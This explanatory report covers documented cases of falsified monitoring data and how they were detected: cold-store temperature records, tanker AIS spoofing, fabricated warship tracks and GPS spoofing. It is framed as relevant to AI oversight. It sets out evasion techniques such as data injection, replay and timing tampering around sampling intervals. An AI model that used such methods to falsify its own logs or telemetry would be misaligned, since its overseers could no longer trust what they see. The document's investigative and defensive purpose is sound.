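# Documented cases of falsified sensor data, and what they mean for AI oversight

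## What does it mean to falsify the data a monitoring system relies on?

A monitoring system uses sensors, records and analysis, partly or wholly automated, to show an overseer what is happening and raise alerts. Coast guards track ships this way, environmental regulators track emissions from factory chimneys, and banks track payments. The people who oversee AI systems depend on logs, which are time-ordered records of what a system did, and on telemetry, the measurements that a program or device automatically sends to whoever monitors it. In all these fields, the overseer seldom sees the event directly. A coast guard officer sees a dot on a screen, and can rely on that dot only if nobody has tampered with the data anywhere between the ship and the screen.

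Falsifying monitoring data means deliberately interfering along that path to make the overseer believe something untrue. Data can also be wrong without being falsified. A corroded sensor can give bad figures for years without anyone intending it, and a bad figure looks the same whatever its cause.

### From event to alert

Five links connect what happens to what the overseer learns:

1. The event itself.
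2. What reaches the sensor: heat, light, sound, radio waves.
3. The sensor's reading, the number into which the instrument turns that stimulus.
4. The transmission or record, which carries the number to the overseer or keeps it for later.
5. The analysis, in which software or a person compares the number with a rule and decides whether to raise an alert.

A commercial freezer has all five. Council Directive 89/108/EEC, published on EUR-Lex, defines quick-frozen food as food that stays at −18 °C or lower "at all points". *Commission Regulation (EC) No 37/2005* (2005) requires warehouses and vehicles to have instruments that record the air temperature "at frequent and regular intervals", and requires the food business to date the records and keep them for at least a year. For shop cold stores under ten cubic metres, national authorities may accept a visible thermometer instead, which leaves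 no record. The event is the temperature of the food, and the air around the probe is what reaches the sensor. The probe produces a reading, a recorder stores it, and an alarm compares it with −18 °C. Even when everyone behaves well, this system can miss food that is too warm, because the limit applies to the food at every point and the probe measures the air at only one.

Suppose the compressor is failing, the fish has warmed to −12 °C, and the manager would rather sell it than destroy it. The manager could hold something colder than the room against the probe, which would then accurately report −20 °C for the few cubic centimetres around it. The manager could also alter the probe so that it reports −12 °C as −19 °C, or rewrite the record. Or the manager could learn when the alarm takes its samples and make sure the room is cold at those moments. Every recorded reading would then be genuine,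 but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the room had stayed cold.

Different checks catch these tricks. Before a trial of refrigerated transport in July 2016, Wageningen UR, a Dutch research organisation, calibrated a temperature probe in ice water, which has a known temperature. The same test would expose a probe that reads seven degrees too low. A chilled probe would pass because it works correctly, and the test would not detect a rewritten record. In the same trial, the standard probe logged one value every 60 minutes, the normal practice of the shipping company Maersk Line, while a reference logger beside it took one every 5 minutes. A 40-minute warm spell can fall entirely between two hourly values, but the faster logger would record it about eight times.

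Security engineers tend to exclude cases like the chilled probe from their field. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) survey ways of disturbing sensor hardware, but leave out heating a temperature sensor with an open flame because the flame changes the quantity the sensor measures. *Sensor Security* (2022) makes the same distinction, excluding changes to a room's pressure made through the ventilation system but including fake signals fed into the pressure sensor's diaphragm. This boundary is sensible for someone designing a circuit, but a food inspector cannot adopt it, because warm fish goes on sale whether someone chilled the probe or faked its signal.

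Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that cryptography has mostly solved the problem of secure communication between digital devices, but "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself". A digital signature lets a recipient check that nobody changed a number after it was signed, but if someone chills a temperature probe, its wrong readings will still have valid signatures.

### Names for the methods

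*Spoofing*, the broadest term, means supplying false data that looks genuine, and it can happen at several points in the chain that carries the data. For satellite navigation (called GPS here, whichever country's satellites supply the signal), the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes measurement spoofing, where a false or delayed signal makes the receiver measure incorrectly, from data spoofing, where someone introduces incorrect digital data for the receiver to use in its calculations.

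*Jamming* acts on what reaches the sensor, drowning out the signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. It usually leaves a gap that an overseer can notice. Spoofing leaves no gap because it "preserves apparent functionality", in the words of *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a study of false positions in world shipping. An overseer has reason to question a freezer record that stops at two in the morning, but not one that continues at −19 °C. Spoofing takes extra work, however. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) points out that an attacker who feeds a sensor a false physical signal must also mask the true one, by overpowering, modifying or cancelling it. The freezer manager has to keep warm air off the probe as well as keep the cold pack on it.

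A *decoy* is a physical object that looks like something else to a sensor or an inspector. It too changes what reaches the sensor, so there may be nothing wrong with the instrument, the record or the software.

*Injection* means inserting false data after the sensor, during transmission or in the record. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of attacks on automatic control, treats the false data as a signal that the attacker adds to the sensor channel. In the simplest form, if the sensor sends *y* and the attacker adds *a*, the monitor receives *y* + *a*. With *y* = −12 and *a* = −7 the freezer alarm receives −19 and stays quiet, while a display on the probe itself would still stand at −12. The review assumes an attacker who knows the detection rule and the threshold for an alarm. For the freezer that assumption costs nothing, since the threshold is in the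 directive. (Usage varies: Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write of "signal injection" when an attacker disturbs the sensor hardware, which is an attack on the reading.)

*Replay* substitutes genuine earlier data for current data. It usually alters the transmission, but an attacker can also change what reaches the sensor, for example by holding an old recording up to a camera. *Cybersecurity Challenges in Distributed Control* (2021) describes an attacker who gains control of a sensor or network node, collects its data and sends it again later, usually while the system is in a steady state. Replay works well on a freezer because its readings are much the same from one normal night to the next.

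Ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through a radio transponder, the Automatic Identification System (AIS). In *self-spoofing*, the ship's own operator makes the transponder report a false position while the real one is known on board, so the data is falsified when it is transmitted. A ship can also appear in the wrong place on the map because a stranger on shore is broadcasting false GPS signals. In that case the data is already false when it reaches the ship's receiver, and the crew may be as badly misled as the coast guard.

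### Who runs the sensor

Under the EU regulation, the food business being monitored installs the temperature recorder, maintains it and stores its output. Similarly, a ship's crew runs the transponder used to track the ship. But a radar satellite, which sends radio pulses towards the sea and records the echoes, belongs to the party doing the monitoring, and no crew can access its electronics or files.

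*We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes a case where the two kinds of sensor disagreed. In April 2023 the New Konk, an oil tanker linked to North Korea, stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its AIS signal put it off the coast of southern China, but satellite observation showed that it had never left its original location. The satellite provided an independent check, which is evidence about the same fact from a source the suspected party does not control.

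Sensors run by the watcher can also be defeated. A decoy can fool a satellite, a transmitter on the ground can jam its radar, and a crew that knows when the satellite passes can plan around it, much as the freezer manager plans around the hourly sample. But the crew has to work from outside the instrument, whereas the manager has access to every step in recording the data, from the probe to the file.

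Much of the research on sensor attacks concerns outsiders. In *SoK*, a systematic account of weaknesses in sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide a modern sensor into a transducer that responds to the physical stimulus, circuits that amplify and digitize the signal, a communication interface and a power supply. They find possible weak points in all four. Most of the studies they review assume an attacker who has no physical access to the sensor and works from a distance with lasers, ultrasound or radio. When Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2019, researchers had openly carried out such attacks only in laboratories. This literature is good evidence of what is possible but weaker evidence of what falsifiers do, because someone like a cold-store manager already has access to the building and doesn't need to attack the sensor from a distance.

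### False alarms and missed cases

A false alarm is an alert for something that has not happened. A missed case is an event that triggers no alert. Someone hiding the fact that fish got warm wants a missed case, and may also get one by setting off so many false alarms that the staff stop responding to them.

Tests for falsification can also raise false alarms and miss real cases. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) presents an algorithm for spotting injected sensor data and proves limits on its errors. The result on missed cases holds for attackers with "a certain minimum energy", which roughly means falsifications large enough to stand out from ordinary noise. A seven-degree shift in a freezer would probably qualify. A half-degree shift might not, even though it would be enough for a manager to make a room at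 −17.6 °C appear to meet its temperature limit.

Conversely, data can look falsified when nobody has tampered with it. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026), a study of interference with satellite navigation at sea, lists several reasons why a single ship's track may look wrong: two vessels using the same identity number, communication faults, a broken sensor on board, or normal operations that look strange. The study concludes that one irregular track cannot establish interference. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of attacks on computer-controlled physical systems, notes that physical attacks on sensors often look no different from environmental anomalies.

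This problem is worse when falsification is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cold stores falsify their data, and a test flags 90 percent of the falsifiers and 5 percent of the honest operators. It will flag 9 falsifiers and about 50 honest operators. Whenever falsification is rarer than false alarms, most flags will fall on honest operators.

### What counts as a documented case

An anomaly is therefore a reason to look further, but a documented case needs firmer evidence: a court finding, a satellite image, a physical measurement, or a statement from an official body or a company. These carry different weight. A guilty plea or a verdict can settle who acted and with what intent, while a charge remains an allegation until a court rules on it. A satellite image can prove that a reported position is false without showing who falsified it. Officials and companies may have their own reasons for what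 they announce, so their statements need attribution.

A freezer case from Mississippi shows why that last point matters. In 2009 Gulf Coast Cold Storage, at the Port of Pascagoula, was freezing poultry for Russia under a trade agreement that set temperature requirements. Prosecutors later charged three employees. According to Clif Burns's 2012 summary on Export Law Blog, the indictment alleged a conspiracy to take carcasses out of the blast freezers before they were cold enough. Burns added that the false-statement charge required proof that the defendants knew their statements were false, which he thought would be hard to establish.

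One of the three, the warehouse supervisor Terry White, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. According to WATTAgNet's *Poultry temperature fraud suspect sentenced to probation fine*, White had directed others to falsify blast-freezer records and restack loads to hide the portions that were too warm. He was sentenced to three years' probation and a $2,000 fine. The false records corrupted the fourth link of the chain, while the restacking changed what an inspector's thermometer would measure. A jury acquitted the other two men. WATTAgNet's *Two men found innocent in poultry temperature fraud case* reports that the jurors accepted that poultry far from a trailer's refrigeration unit will be warmer than poultry close to it. An account based only on the indictment would have wrongly said that all three men falsified the temperatures.

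Sometimes analysts have little more than a suspicious signal. On 23 November 2026 an Iranian oil tanker with no track record signalled that it had sailed past a US blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) calls the trajectory unlikely and stresses that analysts have limited ability to track ships in the area. The signal was broadcast, but it does not by itself identify who sent it.

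The documented cases are also a biased sample, whatever the standard of proof, because they include only falsification that somebody exposed. They cannot show how common falsification is, and they probably over-represent careless falsifiers.

Cases as different as a tanker and a freezer can be compared by asking where the false data entered, who controlled the sensor, what exposed the deception, and how long it lasted. The point of entry determines which checks could have worked. In the New Konk case, the false data entered when the ship's own transponder transmitted a false position, which a satellite exposed. At Pascagoula, it entered through the stacked loads and the records, both controlled by the warehouse's own staff. WATTAgNet's two articles do not make clear what first alerted the authorities. Duration is often the hardest to establish. The New Konk case is dated to April 2023 and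 the Pascagoula case to 2009, but neither account gives the day the deception began. Often only the falsifier knows that day, so the published duration is a minimum.

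## How do ships broadcast false positions, and how are they caught?

AIS, the radio system that showed the New Konk off southern China, began as a way for ships to avoid collisions. A ship's transponder sends short messages over very high frequency (VHF) radio, every few seconds while the ship is under way and every few minutes while at anchor. Some messages give the ship's position, speed, course and heading. Others give its name, call sign, type, dimensions, destination and draught (how deep it sits in the water, which roughly indicates whether it is loaded). Two numbers identify the ship. The Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI) is included in every message and usually changes only when the ship takes a new flag, while the International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stays with the hull for life.

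In an AIS broadcast, a satellite-navigation receiver supplies the position, a technician programs the identity, and an officer types in the destination and the draught. This all happens on board, under the crew's control. Most merchant ships must broadcast. The IMO requires it of ships above 300 tonnes on international voyages, as the International Bar Association's *Russia’s shadow fleet* explains. Warships are exempt, though many switch AIS on in crowded waters.

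An AIS message carries no digital signature. A receiver can check that the message arrived intact, but not that the ship it names sent it or that the ship is where the message puts it. NDTV reports that Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research institute, has pointed out that AIS began decades ago as a safety system, with no defence against the kind of sanctions evasion now going on. Openness suited that original purpose, because an officer in fog wants to see every ship in range, whatever its flag or the age of its equipment, and a captain who gives a false position puts his own ship at risk. Signatures would close only part of the gap, because a ship could sign a false position, just as a freezer probe that someone has chilled could sign a misleading temperature.

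Nearby ships, shore antennas and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and commercial and volunteer networks pool them into maps of world shipping, which gave AIS a second set of users. Sanctions officers track tankers for signs of a call at a Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan port. Fisheries analysts can tell from the shape of a track what gear a boat is using and whether it has met another vessel at sea, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. Coast guards watch choke points such as the English Channel for the "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry sanctioned oil.

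Insurers depend on the tracks too. The New York Times found tankers faking their locations to keep Western insurance that was conditional on obeying the sanctions. FlowingData quotes Samir Madani, co-founder of the ship-tracking service TankerTrackers.com, as putting the value of the oil involved at about $1 billion. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* also lists charterers, brokers, refiners and traders as exposed, since any of them may unknowingly deal with a ship that falsifies its position. None of these users risks colliding with the ship, so they would not notice a false position the way another captain would.

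### The Skipper

On 10 December 2025 the US Coast Guard boarded the Skipper, a 333-metre oil tanker, off Venezuela. US authorities said the ship was stateless, having falsely claimed the flag of Guyana, and was already under sanctions as part of a network financing Hezbollah and Iran's Quds Force. They also said it had been falsifying its AIS position. SkyTruth, an environmental group that works from satellite images, checked that last claim against the ship's track for all of 2025 and published the result as *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity*.

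The first false track began in the Persian Gulf on the evening of 5 July, when the reported positions started forming patterns that a real ship would not make. A European radar satellite, Sentinel-1, imaged the Skipper's reported position at 02:39 UTC on 6 July. The image shows no vessel there, though a steel hull a third of a kilometre long should be clearly visible. The AIS track continued towards the northwest of the Gulf, near Iraqi waters, until 9 July. Madani told SkyTruth that the tanker had actually appeared on 8 July at an oil terminal on Kharg Island, in Iran.

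The Skipper then sailed to the Chinese coast and back to the Gulf, and the images match the AIS positions for this part of the voyage. From there it sailed around South Africa to the northern coast of South America. Its transponder placed it adrift off Guyana from 27 October to 8 December, but imagery that the New York Times published shows it at Venezuela's Jose oil terminal on 18 November. SkyTruth also cites several optical images from another European satellite, Sentinel-2, to support its reading of the Guyana track.

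The radar image shows that the position reported at 02:39 on 6 July was false, and the Jose imagery shows the same for 18 November. Falsification between such moments is inferred from the shape of the track, so SkyTruth writes that the ship was "likely" falsifying its position for the rest of each period. It also writes that the operators "likely" did this on purpose. Some caution about intent is reasonable because interference from outside the ship had displaced its reported position for half an hour on the afternoon of 5 July, but such interference would hardly explain a ship that seemed to drift off Guyana for six weeks while it loaded in Venezuela. The Skipper presumably took on crude at Kharg Island, but SkyTruth has only a sighting at the terminal and no record of the cargo.

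In this case the false data entered through the ship's own transmissions. Its operators controlled the transponder, and satellites provided an independent check. The July deception lasted about four days and the one off Guyana about 42. How long they went undetected is harder to establish. The radar image that disproved the July track existed within hours, but SkyTruth compared the two only after the boarding, about five months later. Such images expose a false track only if someone makes that comparison, and there are a great many tracks to check. The US government has not disclosed when or how it worked out where the ship was, as Scientific American noted in the week of the seizure.

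### How analysts test a track

Much of the public work on false ship positions comes from one analyst, Bjorn Bergman, who works for SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch. In an article for SkyTruth (2023), he analyzed the tracks of four tankers, the Ginza, the Tivy Gold, the Katsuyama and the Loura B. Between January and May 2023, all four broadcast positions in the western Black Sea, sometimes for weeks, while they were hundreds of miles away. The Ginza sent more than 12,000 false positions between 18 January and 5 March.

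An automatic comparison with radar images gave the first sign that the Tivy Gold was broadcasting false positions. Sentinel-1's radar works through cloud and darkness, and metal hulls appear in its images as bright spots. Bergman's software extracts these spots and pairs them with the AIS positions broadcast at the same time. Unmatched spots are ships that aren't broadcasting. To find false positions, the software looks for ships over 80 metres long that repeatedly broadcast a position where the radar shows no spot. Eleven images between 18 February and 1 April showed no spot at the Tivy Gold's broadcast position, though the radar detected the ship normally before and after the periods of false positions and in the gap between them. Even if the radar missed a large tanker one time in ten, and the failures were independent, the probability of it missing the ship in all eleven images would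 be one in a hundred billion.

The test has limits. Bergman says Europe gets about one radar image every other day, so a false position that lasts an afternoon may fall between two passes. Small boats may not show up, and rough seas degrade the image. A spot shows only a ship's approximate dimensions, so a false position in a crowded anchorage could coincide with another ship and go undetected. An empty patch of sea at the reported position shows that the ship was not there, but not where it was. To find the Ginza, Bergman needed sharper commercial images, which showed a tanker closely resembling it at a dock in the Russian port of Taman from 9 to 11 February.

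He knew to look at Taman because of which shore antennas were receiving the ships' messages. AIS uses VHF radio, which reaches little farther than the line of sight, and according to SkyTruth, 99 percent of the AIS messages that shore antennas receive come from within 50 nautical miles. Yet an antenna at Kerch was receiving the Ginza and the Tivy Gold while both reported positions some 400 miles to the southwest. Another in the Russian port of Novorossiysk was receiving the Loura B. A crew can put any coordinates into a message, but the signal still comes from the ship's real location, so investigators can tell that a reported position is false and that the ship is somewhere within range of the receiving antenna.

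Unusual weather can carry VHF signals much farther than normal, so a single distant reception is weak evidence of a false position, but weeks of them are hard to explain otherwise. The more serious weakness is gaps in antenna coverage. The Kerch antenna stopped operating in late March 2023, for unknown reasons, and the Katsuyama's false track ran from 5 March to 10 April. Radar images show no ship at the positions the Katsuyama broadcast, but no identifiable antenna received its signals, and where it spent that month is still unknown. On the open ocean, there are no shore antennas in range. The test also doesn't help when the false position is close to the true one. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in September 2023 two tankers lay side by side off southern Greece, one pumping oil into the other, while the AIS position was a little over 6 kilometres off. Any antenna that could receive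 signals from the true position could plausibly have received them from the false one.

A third test uses only the track itself, since false tracks sometimes show movements that are physically impossible. On 25 March 2023 the Tivy Gold's reported position jumped instantly from a line of positions near Burgas, in Bulgaria, to the dock at Taman, 400 miles away. A tanker making 15 knots needs about a day to cover that distance. The positions at the dock were real, and Bergman suggests that the falsifying software lapsed or that the port authorities insisted on real positions. When the ship left two days later, its track jumped straight back to Bulgaria. Analysts also look for speeds that do not fit the ship. Lloyd's List's *Spoofing tanker completes Russia cargo STS with sanctions-linked suezmaxes* describes how an improbable speed and course gave away the Atila, a very large tanker taking on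 Russian crude off Morocco. The crudest false tracks cross dry land, which The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* calls a "dead giveaway".

False positions can also be detected when a ship appears to be at anchor. An anchored ship swings with wind and current, and AIS coordinates are fine enough to register a shift of 20 centimetres, so its real positions form an irregular cluster on the map. The Loura B's reported positions off Romania all fell inside a small, neat rectangle. Other false tracks repeated the same stretch of voyage identically, which no helmsman could do.

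A more careful falsifier could avoid these mistakes. For example, shifting the ship's true track by 6 kilometres would preserve all of its natural wobble. Jumps can also occur without falsification. The Ginza's track includes stray points in the South Atlantic, which Bergman sets aside because GPS interference in the Black Sea could account for them. He relies on the long false segments and on the agreement between tests that would go wrong for different reasons.

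SkyTruth says it cannot be sure why the operators falsified their tracks. The Ginza docked at a berth for sunflower seed oil, although Taman also exports oil products and hiding a cargo of Russian fuel would be the more obvious motive. The Katsuyama later used the same berth while broadcasting its true position, and port records in India show that it delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower seed oil. SkyTruth suggests that the practice has spread because some AIS transmitters now have a built-in feature for broadcasting false tracks. It calls on flag states and port states to explicitly require ships to broadcast their real positions.

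### Warships that were somewhere else

In the cases above, the false positions came from the ships' own transponders. In 2021 Bergman described tracks that no ship appears to have broadcast. He had come across the technique in a harmless form, when groups of sailing boats showed up on AIS maps hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, apparently received by shore antennas with a range of 60 miles at most. The boats were entrants in simulated races on a website. Whoever ran the races had generated realistic AIS positions for them and fed these into a public site that accepts data from contributors, and from there they spread to other data providers. Because the positions were added to the pooled data and not sent by radio, a real yacht crossing that part of the ocean would not have seen the boats on its screen.

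Then the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that nine Swedish naval vessels had appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. This gave Bergman a set of tracks known to be fabricated, which analysts rarely have. He compared them with genuine traffic and at first found no difference. But AIS messages also contain data that maps don't display, including data that transponders use to coordinate their transmissions, and in the full messages he found a pattern that appeared only in the false ones. Global Fishing Watch did not publish the details of the pattern, which would have shown the fabricator what to fix.

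Bergman then automatically searched a worldwide AIS database for the pattern. It appeared in the tracks of nearly a hundred ships between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021. Almost all were warships, most of them American or European. Many of the tracks also contained ordinary positions.

An unusual naval transponder reporting true positions might also produce the shared pattern, so Bergman compared the tracks with satellite images. In every case he could check where the pattern was present, the image showed no ship at the reported position. When the pattern was absent, images showed the same vessels where they were reported to be every time, which rules out the possibility that the satellites were bad at detecting them. He confirmed false positions for 15 naval vessels from seven countries. The rest remain suspected cases because no image coincided with the suspect track.

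The evidence used to confirm that tracks were false varied from case to case. AIS data placed the US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea on 18 September 2020, heading for the Baltic. The radar image for that day shows no 100-metre ship at that position, although two Norwegian trawlers of 35 and 27 metres are clearly visible nearby. The false track reached the Baltic on 23 September, and on 27 September a genuine position placed the ship off Virginia, too far away to reach in four days. On 17 September 2020, AIS data showed the British aircraft carrier Queen Elizabeth off Ireland with five British, Dutch and Belgian warships. An optical satellite image shows none of the six, and public photographs and news reports place them in port elsewhere. One of the most provocative tracks took the American destroyer Roosevelt four nautical miles into Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad.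 That track was too brief for any satellite to have caught, but Bergman argues that a real entry would have made news.

A June 2021 case in the Black Sea shows how false positions could misrepresent a military confrontation. On 18 and 19 June, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but witnesses and a live webcam showed both ships still at the dock. Four days later the Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The ship kept its AIS on, so there was a genuine record of its course. Global Fishing Watch argues that if the ship had turned AIS off, a fabricated track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively.

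Nobody has established who made the tracks. A falsified transponder is at least aboard a ship with an owner and a crew, but these tracks could be traced only to shore stations, and to several of them rather than one. Some stations were too far away to have received the positions they reported. One in Gdynia, Poland, logged a position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Others were close enough to have received a real ship's signal. No satellite received any of the suspect positions, which fits Bergman's hypothesis that someone generated them with a simulator and inserted them into the shore networks, though Bergman could not say how. The tracks' content does not identify the culprit either. Most of the apparent intrusions were by NATO or allied ships into waters that Russia holds or claims, but in June 2021 two Russian warships also appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. The fabricator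 may have wanted to test the method, or to make people distrust public tracking sites.

The search worked because every fabricated track had the same trace, and because the Swedish Navy had confirmed that the first nine were false. A different program would leave a different trace, which this search would miss.

### Tankers in two places at once

On 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged oil tanker Pirop broadcast two positions at once, one near the Bosporus, the strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and the other about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) links the double broadcast to a Turkish rule that ships must transmit their position while passing through the strait. Some tankers complied by briefly broadcasting their true position over AIS while leaving the false broadcast running.

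In October 2026, the Financial Times first reported that at least 12 sanctioned tankers were using identical devices to send false, "frozen" positions, according to ТСН's *Російські танкери навчилися «бути у двох місцях одночасно»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the report. Six of the tankers were sending two positions at once through two AIS transponders. The false coordinates did not drift at all, and the positions were all stuck at 08:13 UTC. Olly Ballinger, who studies the shadow fleet at University College London, made the count and takes the repetition across so many ships as a sign of coordination. The operators may also have bought the same product from the same supplier, which would be a weaker kind of coordination.

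His count is the best current one, but it covers only tankers in the Black Sea that share one telltale fault, not those that falsify their positions by other means. *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (h.ua, 2026) cites an estimate by the shipping-data company Windward that the whole shadow fleet has 1,229 vessels above 20,000 tonnes deadweight. Twelve tankers are about one percent of that, but this percentage is not the rate of falsification across the fleet.

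The reports describe two motives: the long-standing one of avoiding sanctions, and protecting Russian ships from Ukrainian drone attacks. Kyiv said in late September that it had hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence, a maritime data company, called the double broadcasts "a new behavior" among sanctioned tankers in the area. She thought they were probably part of a Russian effort to protect its ships as the European Union and Ukraine increased the pressure. Dmytro Pletenchuk, a Ukrainian Navy spokesman and so not a neutral source, had already said in January that Russia falsified positions both to confuse Ukrainian monitoring and to shield tankers and crews from the consequences of carrying sanctioned oil, according to UNITED24 Media.

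Nearly all of the tankers in Ballinger's group had moved to the Russian flag within the past year, and most carry nets and metal frames against drones, h.ua reports. The operator of a tanker that is already under sanctions and openly flies the Russian flag has less to gain from hiding the ship's connection with Russia, though it may still want to hide a particular cargo from a particular buyer. The nets suggest that operators expect drone attacks. Drones therefore seem to be the better explanation for what changed in 2026, with sanctions as the reason the ships already had the equipment to broadcast false positions.

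The Pirop was caught by the simplest test, a search for one identity in two places. If one MMSI transmits from two points 800 kilometres apart at the same moment, at least one position is false, unless two ships are using the same number by mistake. An analyst can find the duplicate without a satellite, but must then rule out a second, real ship and determine which position is false. In the Pirop's case, the lack of drift showed which one it was. The test works only while both signals are being broadcast. The Pirop's true transponder was on because Turkey required it, but a tanker that stays out of the Bosporus can keep its true transponder off, so that only the false position appears on the map.

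Checks on a ship's position fail when two ships swap identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes a manoeuvre off the British Isles known as a "handshake". A tanker carrying sanctioned oil drifts close to a fishing vessel, and when the two separate, each broadcasts the other's identity. Each identity still appears in only one place, neither track jumps, the receiving antennas are in range, and radar shows a ship at each position, because both ships are broadcasting their true positions under false names. The swap can still be detected from the ships' appearance. Radar gives a ship's approximate length, so a fishing boat as long as a tanker ought to attract attention if someone compares that length with the registered dimensions. The crew of a patrol aircraft or coast guard cutter would see the mismatch at once.

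Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin, who follows the shadow fleet for the British defence institute RUSI, has noticed more manipulation of position data north of Scotland and west of Ireland as tankers divert from the Channel to waters where fewer people can see them, according to RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026). A ship can also change its identity permanently, which takes longer. The New Konk, for example, was repainted, renamed F.Lonline and given a new MMSI.

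### What boarding parties find

These tests examine only the signal, so someone has to go aboard to find out who on the ship did what. In June 2026 the U.S. Coast Guard's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* announced that cyber specialists had for the first time joined boarding teams in operations against the shadow fleet, which the Coast Guard calls the dark fleet. SecureWorld's *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* says the teams documented hardware set up specifically to falsify AIS, along with remote-access programs that let an outsider operate the ship's computers unattended.

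Coast Guard specialists gave more detail at DEF CON 34, a computer-security conference. BlackSeaNews' *Берегова охорона США розкрила деталі того, як «тіньовий флот» РФ приховує свою* reports that some tankers had several transponders that the crew could switch between, and others had software for sending false coordinates. One ship had a Windows program for producing images of ship's stamps, so that its papers could match whatever name and IMO number it was using at the time. Finds like these can help show intent. A radar image can't, because the false position it reveals may have an innocent cause, unlike a forged stamp. But investigators can get this evidence only from the few ships that a navy or coast guard is willing to stop, and it can be destroyed before they collect it. In some of the operations, outsiders tried to wipe the ship's computers remotely after the Coast Guard had detained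 the ship.

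## What happens when satellite navigation is falsified for a whole area?

When someone falsifies satellite navigation for a whole area, receivers there start to compute wrong positions, whoever owns them. Crews may therefore not know where their ships are, whereas the operators of the Skipper and the Pirop knew where theirs were.

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time, and the receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite. With four satellites, it can solve for latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own clock. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so anyone who can shift the apparent arrival times by some tens of microseconds can move the calculated position by kilometres.

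Genuine satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, as Georgia Tech's *When GPS Lies at Sea* explains, so a transmitter on the coast can easily overpower them. The signal format is public, and most civilian signals carry nothing that proves who sent them, so a receiver that locks on to the strongest signal in the right format will accept a counterfeit. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, he explains that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna.

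The receiver then passes its false position to the ship's electronic chart and to the AIS transponder, which broadcasts it. On a map of world shipping, the track can look just like that of a tanker hiding a port call, even though the ship's equipment works and the crew has not lied. An analyst has to check whether nearby ships are also displaced, because a false signal in the air affects many ships, while a crew that falsifies its own position affects only one.

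### A search for ships displaced together

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, by Anna Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applies this idea worldwide. The team used AIS data that the company Spire Global had collected from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025, and processed it in two stages.

The first stage looks at each ship alone. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects through noisy measurements, keeps a running estimate of the ship's position and velocity. To predict where the ship will be next, it assumes that speed and heading stay the same:

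predicted position = last estimated position + velocity × time elapsed

That is a fair assumption for a large ship over a few minutes. When the next AIS report arrives, the software measures how far the reported position is from the predicted one, then corrects its estimate using a weighted combination of the two. It starts over if the gap between reports is longer than seven minutes, because prediction errors build up quickly.

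A reported position counts as anomalous if it is more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is on land (with a one-kilometre allowance along the coast). These limits are deliberately loose. Common container ships have design speeds of 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol craft have sprint speeds of 35 to 45. Unintentional GPS and AIS errors can reach hundreds of metres, so a distance limit of one or two kilometres would have produced more false alarms.

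Suppose a container ship is making 18 knots, which carries it about 1.1 kilometres in two minutes. If its next report, two minutes later, puts it 40 kilometres away, the ship would have had to travel at 1,200 kilometres an hour, or about 648 knots. That is more than ten times the speed test's limit, and the reported position is roughly 40 kilometres from the predicted one.

A garbled message could cause one such jump, so the software records an episode only when at least 70 percent of the points in a 30-minute window are anomalous. For a ship that reports once a minute, that means at least 21 of 30 points. The episode ends once the ship has gone 120 minutes without an anomaly.

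The second stage compares ships by drawing a line for each episode from the last good position before it to the first good position after it. Lines from different ships that cross suggest a common cause, and where at least five crossings fall within a 50-kilometre radius, the software marks a possible zone. It discards ships whose episodes don't overlap with any other ship's, treating them as cases of self-spoofing or faulty transmitters, which excludes a lone tanker like the Skipper.

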